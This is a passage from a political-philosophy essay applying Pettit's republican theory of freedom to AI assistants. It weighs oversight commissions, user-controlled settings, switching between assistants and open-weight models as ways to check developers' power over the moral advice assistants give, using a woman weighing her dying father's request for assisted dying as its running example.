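Even a good national commission would have authority in only one country, while the same assistant answers people in a hundred countries. Hamilton thinks this mismatch gives technology companies much of their unaccountable power. His examples come mainly from social media. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook's executives had to decide whether to block it. Before an election in Turkey, Musk agreed to the leadership's demands to restrict some posts on X. In both cases, the people affected by the decision had no authority over the executives who made it.

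Hamilton adds that companies innovate faster than legislators can follow, and so regulate themselves. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable, but a private company had in effect removed a candidate from an election. He also criticizes the "Supreme Court" that Facebook set up to rule on what people may post. Meta has promised to obey that board's rulings on individual posts, and no developer has promised as much to users who object to an assistant's moral answers. But Meta wrote the board's terms, and a developer that set up a similar board for its assistant could write terms that exclude the complaints it least wants to hear.

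Hamilton therefore wants people to press for supranational institutions, modelled on the European Union, that could settle disputes between users and developers. He criticises Susskind for mostly leaving aside global governance. Susskind expects separate rules in each country to burden multinational companies. Hamilton replies that such rules give these companies room to do as they like, since no single country can control them.

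Hamilton is right that a small country has little power over a developer that could withdraw its assistant from the market. But Pettit's conditions for contestation are harder to meet internationally. The Dutch and the Saudis share fewer assumptions about assisted dying than two Dutch neighbours do, and they may not trust the same judges. A supranational court is also further from the woman than a national one, and governments that want to control what their citizens read would expect to help choose its members. Such a court would have the best chance of meeting Pettit's conditions if it dealt only with misrepresentation, because people who disagree about assisted dying can still agree that an assistant shouldn't invent statistics or misquote the Koran.

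### Organised groups and majorities

The people who benefit most from a right to object may be those who are already good at objecting. The standard explanation comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, whom Pettit cites. When a policy helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, the few have more reason to organise and find it easier to do so. If a developer let people challenge its answers about assisted dying, most of the complaints would probably come from churches, right-to-die campaigns and care-home companies, rather than from people like the woman at the hospital.

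Pettit regards movements for causes such as public health or consumer rights as unofficial representatives, who are probably more important than elected ones for contesting what governments do. A disability organisation that tests assistants every month can catch a slant that none of its members would have noticed alone. Organised complaints become a problem when the forum counts them instead of judging them. A commission should give an argument the same hearing whether it comes from one person or in twenty thousand copies of the same email.

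Where lobbies dominate a question, Pettit suggests a *deliberative poll*, an idea from the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers bring together a random sample of perhaps 300 people, give them time to learn about the question and discuss it, and then ask for their opinions. The woman is as likely to be in the sample as a professional campaigner. However, participants learn about assisted dying partly from briefing material, which its writers could slant just as a developer could slant a summary, so people from opposing sides would have to approve the material first.

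Majorities pose a different danger. Pettit describes how Michael Dukakis, who had kept sentences comparatively light as governor of Massachusetts, suffered in the 1988 presidential campaign after his opponent drew attention to a horrific crime by a prisoner on furlough. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but one vivid case mattered more to voters. An assistant that explained the law on assisted dying to a thousand families, and then to one heir intent on murder, could easily lose public support in the same way. Voters may also treat a practical question as a test of their morals. Pettit says that many people, if asked whether the law should allow prostitution, will express disapproval of it instead of comparing the effects of regulation and prohibition. They might similarly give their opinion of assisted dying when asked whether AI should discuss it.

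The same danger motivates Hamilton's objection to Susskind's proposal that a majority set the moral standards for algorithms. Susskind makes the survival of the democratic state the most basic goal of his "digital republicanism". Hamilton thinks this has the order backwards, because Pettit values democracy for the freedom it protects. If a town voted to have assistants describe Jehovah's Witnesses as dangerous cranks, it would have followed Susskind's procedure, but the Witnesses would have good reason to fear their neighbours.

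Susskind could repair his standard by using Pettit's account of shared reasons. Pettit excludes appeals to one group's advantage and to ideals that only some people hold, but he includes complaints that others can recognise as reasonable, such as that a policy will make life hard for an ethnic minority. If "the moral standards of the community" meant only considerations that everyone accepts as relevant, the Witnesses could appeal to them against the town. They would also need the right to bring that appeal as individuals. Sparks and Jayaram explain that Pettit supplements equal votes with such a right of contestation so that the majority can't dominate anyone.

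### Who checks the commission?

A body strong enough to make OpenAI rewrite its assistant's answers about dying might make the company rewrite them to suit the body itself. It would then have the power over people's thinking that it was supposed to remove from the company, perhaps through every company's assistant at once. Simpson raises the same dilemma about a people strong enough to resist its government.

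Pettit answers that citizens have no joint plan for attacking a fellow citizen. Kolodny objects that they don't need one, since they could stop restraining the government and let it attack that person. Pettit thinks this is a mistake, because the fact that drivers all follow the rules of the road doesn't mean they have a plan to abandon them together.

That may be a good defence of citizens, but it doesn't apply to a commission. A commission has a director, a budget and regular meetings, so it can quite easily decide to stop enforcing its rules against a company whose assistant it likes. It can also pursue a company whose assistant it dislikes. The federal rules against "woke AI" show that officials may have firm ideas about which slant to look for.

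Pettit's older advice for this problem, which he describes as guarding against the guardian, is to keep a state from choosing whom to treat badly by making its laws general, stable and the same for everyone. The state probably can't be held to those laws unless separate authorities, including independent courts, check one another. He insists that others must impose these limits on officials. Officials who merely accept them as ideals could stop accepting them, just as a developer can withdraw a promise.

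For assistants, this suggests a commission with narrow powers. It could order a correction when an assistant misstates a fact, misdescribes an argument or departs from its developer's published rules, but it couldn't tell a developer which moral view to favour. A different body would write the commission's guidelines, and developers and users could both appeal its orders to a court. If the bishop then lost a complaint that the assistant should condemn assisted dying, he would have reason to regard the result as what Pettit calls tough luck. Pettit's test requires that the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision without any hostility towards him, though some commissioners may in fact have been hostile.

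Even with narrow powers, the commission's officials could pursue every error that hurt their own side and overlook the rest, just as an editor can give a newspaper a political line by rejecting articles she dislikes. The commission should therefore have to publish both its orders and the complaints it rejects, with reasons for each. The bishop and the humanist could then compare how it had treated similar complaints from each side, and whichever had been treated worse could use the comparison as evidence in court.

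## User control and the freedom to switch

If a user could set an assistant's moral outlook herself, or switch to a better assistant, she would have less need of a commission and less to fear from one. Both options fall under the third of Pettit's three remedies, which is to give the weaker party new resources. She could use either without first persuading an official that she was right.

### Choosing the assistant's outlook

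The woman whose dying father wants her help can already change a good deal. ChatGPT lets her write standing instructions for all her conversations and delete things it has stored about her. OpenAI treats balance as a default, so she may ask for one side's case on assisted dying. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to give blunt feedback, or to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss their troubles, provided nothing indicates that they are at risk. But she can't change either company's hard rules or undo what the model learned in training. If she uses the model through another firm's product, such as a companion app for carers, that firm may have removed some of these choices.

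A user who asks a model to adopt a particular outlook may not get it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model "steerable" if it can faithfully adopt a given perspective on request, and distinguishes this from presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, which is roughly OpenAI's default on euthanasia. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling et al., 2025) measured how far prompts could shift models towards different personas, and found that many models had limited steerability. The models already leaned one way before prompting, and on many dimensions they were easier to push in one direction than the other. If the same is true of views about dying, a humanist and a Catholic could write equally clear instructions, and the model could adopt one outlook more faithfully than the other. The Catholic, for example, might get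 answers that use the Church's vocabulary but not its reasoning.

A setting gives a user control only if it meets three conditions. She must know what the default is, since she won't correct a slant she hasn't noticed. Changing the setting must change the advice as well as the wording. And the developer must not be able to remove the option at will, because it would then have the same unchecked power over her as a friend who holds the key to her alcohol cupboard and answers to nobody.

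Current products do worst on the last condition. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after many of them complained. It withdrew the model again in February 2026. The complaints delayed the withdrawal by six months, but OpenAI made the decision both times.

Hamilton hopes that the market will encourage companies to give users more control. He points to social media platforms with a "Not Interested" button and to Apple, which lets people ask apps not to track them elsewhere. But Apple's button mainly restricts other companies. *Flood the Zone with Shit* describes a less encouraging 2014 experiment in which Facebook let users turn off its ranking of their news feeds and read posts in chronological order. Those users spent less time on the site and posted less, so Facebook had a commercial reason not to offer the choice. A developer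 might have a similar reason not to offer a more critical assistant if users who chose it talked to it less.

### Taylor's case for leaving

Pettit is fairly relaxed about competitive markets. In *Republicanism and Markets*, the political theorist Robert Taylor quotes Pettit's view that in a well-functioning labour market "no one would be at the mercy of a master", because a mistreated worker could find another job. Pettit is also untroubled by a shopkeeper undercutting a rival, as long as the rival can cut prices in return and neither has far more bargaining power.

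Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, argues that republicans should celebrate such markets, not just tolerate them. He borrows two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Voice* means complaining, voting and contesting decisions, and *exit* means leaving. Republicans have mostly relied on voice, so Taylor adapts Pettit's story of the alcohol cupboard to show what exit can add. Suppose many people competed to look after your key, at different prices and with different standards of service. You would hardly need to explain your wishes to any of them, because you could drop a keeper who was careless or bossy. Keepers who knew you could leave would also take your complaints more seriously, and you might never need to leave.

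He also thinks voice is dangerous when the state enforces it. Officials need discretion to decide whose complaints deserve a remedy, and they can use it to make money, favor their own class or promote an ideology. This objection would apply to a commission that corrected assistants' answers, whereas users can switch to another assistant without anyone ruling on their complaints.

Taylor accepts that managers will always have some discretion over workers, and compares it to a sushi chef's. A customer who orders the chef's choice gives up control of her dinner, but she expects to enjoy the surprise, she could have eaten somewhere else, and both of them understand that the chef won't serve her a burrito. Taylor concludes that the chef has no arbitrary power over her. A user who lets an assistant choose how to discuss her father's request seems to be in much the same position.

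A diner can taste whether the fish is good, but a slanted summary reads just like a fair one. Competition between assistants will therefore mostly discourage the faults that users notice, such as rudeness or slow replies, and may even encourage flattery. Taylor's ideal market assumes perfect information, and he wants public agencies to tell workers about their rights and about other jobs because ignorance keeps people with bad employers. By the same reasoning, the freedom to switch assistants requires somebody to test them and publish the results.

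*Les impasses du républicanisme de marché* (Spitz, 2017) objects that Taylor wavers between using exit to strengthen voice and using it to replace voice. Hirschman had warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people best able to complain are often the first to leave. When wealthy families move their children to private schools, for example, the public schools lose their most effective critics. Hirschman thought that a strict monopoly could sometimes be better than a market with a little competition, because its unhappy customers would have to stay and press it to improve.

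Taylor replies that the damage comes from letting only some people leave. As leaving gets easier, the most vulnerable are worse off at first, because their articulate neighbours have gone. They become better off once they can leave too, so he would give them the money and information to do so.

Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice applies less to assistants than to schools. A child attends one school at a time, but a journalist can use several assistants at once and complain about all of them. But someone has to make switching practical for other users, and Spitz notes that Taylor himself accepts that this takes democratic politics, so exit depends on voice even on Taylor's account.

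### What keeps users where they are

Taylor says that exit restrains the powerful only if it is legal, affordable for the person leaving, and costly to the powerful. The woman is free to leave ChatGPT, and several competitors offer free versions. But her departure alone costs OpenAI almost nothing, so she depends on other users being ready to leave for the same reason.

Hoeksema discusses a survey by Pinar Akman in several countries, in which most consumers used more than one platform or had changed platforms, and generally reported good service and enough choice. Yet most didn't know how Google and Facebook made their money. They disliked the collection of their data, but only 7 per cent would rather pay for a search engine than use a free one, and only 10 per cent would rather pay for a social network. Hoeksema compares teaching people how platforms work to showing prisoners how a lock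 works, and doubts that such lessons or more competition would do much to reduce the imbalance of knowledge between platforms and users.

An assistant is harder to leave than a search engine because it may have built up a detailed record of its user. After six months, that record may include her father's illness, her brother's temper and her own doubts, while a competitor has none of this. A right to take the record with her would make switching easier. But if it includes the assistant's summaries of what matters to her, she could carry that assistant's slant into the new product.

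Some people don't choose their assistant. A hospital may supply one to its nurses, or a school to its pupils, who can't abandon it without leaving their job or school. Hamilton gives two reasons why opting out of digital platforms isn't enough, and the first is similar. He says that avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up email and document storage that people need for work. His second reason is that nobody can escape the platforms' influence on elections by opting out.

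Switching also doesn't help much if all the assistants have similar defaults. Competition law could break up an agreement between developers to promote one view of assisted dying, much as Taylor wants it to break up employers' agreements to hold down wages. But there would be no agreement to break up if developers arrived at the same view separately. The woman would then need a supplier with a reason to be different, such as a church or a humanist association.

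### A copy that nobody can take back

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a suitable computer can download such an *open-weight* model and run it. The developer can't then alter that copy, add hidden instructions to it or switch it off. If the woman ran one at home, its outlook would stay the same until she changed it, which no setting in ChatGPT can ensure.

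Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, gives a reason to think this differs in kind from having many suppliers. He argues that workers with reasonable alternatives to a job can still be dominated if they need other people's cooperation or permission to produce anything. On that view, the woman can choose among ten assistants but still needs permission from one of ten companies. Taylor would answer that ten companies competing for her business have little power over her, and he is probably right where customers can judge the product. Bryan's argument is stronger for work than for moral advice, because people need an income and the woman could manage without an assistant. His argument matters more for someone who has come to rely on one.

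Running a copy of an open model at home has serious limits. The most capable open models need expensive equipment, so most people would use them through a hosting company, which could add its own instructions and control access in the developer's place. A home copy also keeps any slant the original developer trained into it. Other people can retrain the model as well, including a campaign group that then offers its own version to the public.

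A fixed copy of a model is easier to check, which helps even people who never run one. A university can put ten thousand questions to the model this year and repeat them next year, knowing that nobody has changed it. If the university finds a slant, other people can repeat the test, publish a correction or avoid that model.

A library or a patients' association could run an open-weight model for people without the equipment, and members could elect whoever writes the system prompt. This would be a small example of the *digital commons* that Hoeksema favours, in which people share and govern digital resources together, as they do with Wikipedia. Hoeksema admits that a majority might still dominate a minority, and that such projects take time and effort while commercial rivals offer something easier for free. He wants governments to fund them steadily and citizens to accept some inconvenience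 to have an alternative. That may be a lot to ask of someone who is nursing her father, and it is more reasonable to ask it of the library.

### When an update changes the advice

Suppose the woman has talked to an assistant about her father most evenings for six months. It used to ask what he had wanted when he was well and what she could live with afterwards. After an update, it talks mainly about his right to decide. The new answers are accurate and kind, and she notices the difference only because she rereads an old conversation.

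She first uses the settings to tell the assistant to give her own conscience as much weight as her father's wishes. This may restore something close to the old balance if the developer had only changed the system prompt. If it had retrained the model, she may get the same advice with a paragraph about conscience added at the end. In both cases, she had to work out what was missing before she could write the instruction, and the next update may weaken its effect.

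Next she asks two competing assistants the same question. This is useful even if she stays, because their answers help her see what her own assistant leaves out. One of them seems more balanced, so she considers switching. She would have to explain six months of illness and family quarrels again, or hand over a file of them, to a company that could also change its assistant next month. If thousands of users left over the same change, the first developer would probably reverse it, but most of them don't have an old conversation to compare with.

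If she had used her own copy of an open-weight model from the start, the update would not have reached her, and the assistant would still ask about her conscience. She can't download last month's version of her current model because the developer never published its weights. Her own copy would also still describe last year's law, so if parliament had since legalised assisted dying or tightened the rules, its advice about her options would be out of date. She would do better to use the copy for thinking things through and check the law elsewhere.

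Each remedy would be more useful if the developer had to warn her before changing how the assistant handles moral questions. The developer could describe the change in plain words and keep the old version running for several months, so that she had time to compare the two and move her records if she wanted to. Neither step would stop the developer from improving its model, and a regulator could check both without deciding what anyone should think about dying.

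### Limits on what users may set

The most obvious objection to user control is that people will use it to make assistants agree with them. If the woman tells her assistant to support whatever she decides, it will stop testing her reasons, and she may end up less able to revise her views than a user with no settings.

Republicans can't simply forbid this, because she is choosing her own reading, as she does when she buys only one newspaper, and no one else's will is involved. Praise that passes for an honest assessment can be interference, but praise she asked for doesn't deceive her, at least while she remembers asking for it. By the winter she may have forgotten, so republicans can require the assistant to show which settings are on and to remind her of them when she asks whether her argument is any good. They can also ask that agreement never be the default, since otherwise the developer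 would be choosing flattery for everyone who leaves the settings alone. She might even use the settings to bind herself, as Pettit's drinker does with the cupboard, by telling the assistant to argue against her and to ignore any request to stop until the next day.

Settings can also give one person power over another. A husband who sets up the family's assistant could instruct it to recommend obedience to wives. When his wife asks whether she should go back to work, she gets what looks like impartial advice, and he has the same hidden power over her that critics fear developers have. Under Pettit's test, a basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at the same time. People can all set the values of their own assistants at once, but they can't all set each other's. A setting should therefore bind only the person who chose it, and anyone else who uses the assistant should be able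 to see the setting and turn it off.

Young children need a different rule because, as Taylor concedes, they can't use exit responsibly and must rely on their parents' consciences and, in extreme cases, on the law. A parent may reasonably give an eight-year-old a Catholic assistant, just as she may choose a Catholic school. But no setting should make the assistant hide sources of help from a child who says someone at home is hitting him. A sixteen-year-old should be able to ask it what other people believe and get an accurate answer.

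The woman's father has never used the assistant, so he can't change its settings or stop using it. Yet its answers may affect whether she understands his request as a settled wish or as a plea for better pain relief. Hamilton's point that people who opt out still live with the results applies more directly to him than to any voter. If she told the assistant never to mention hospices, she would be limiting her own information, but he might die without the care he wanted.

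His protection has to come partly from rules that his daughter can't switch off. She could have the assistant argue for or against assisted dying, but it would still have to describe the alternatives accurately when she asked what to do about him, and refuse to help anyone put pressure on him. Developers already impose fixed rules, and republicans needn't object to rules just because they are fixed. They should ask whom each rule protects and who can challenge it. They can accept a rule that protects the father and that he or his daughter could contest before someone other than the developer, but not one that stops a user from asking for an unfashionable moral view because it might embarrass the company.
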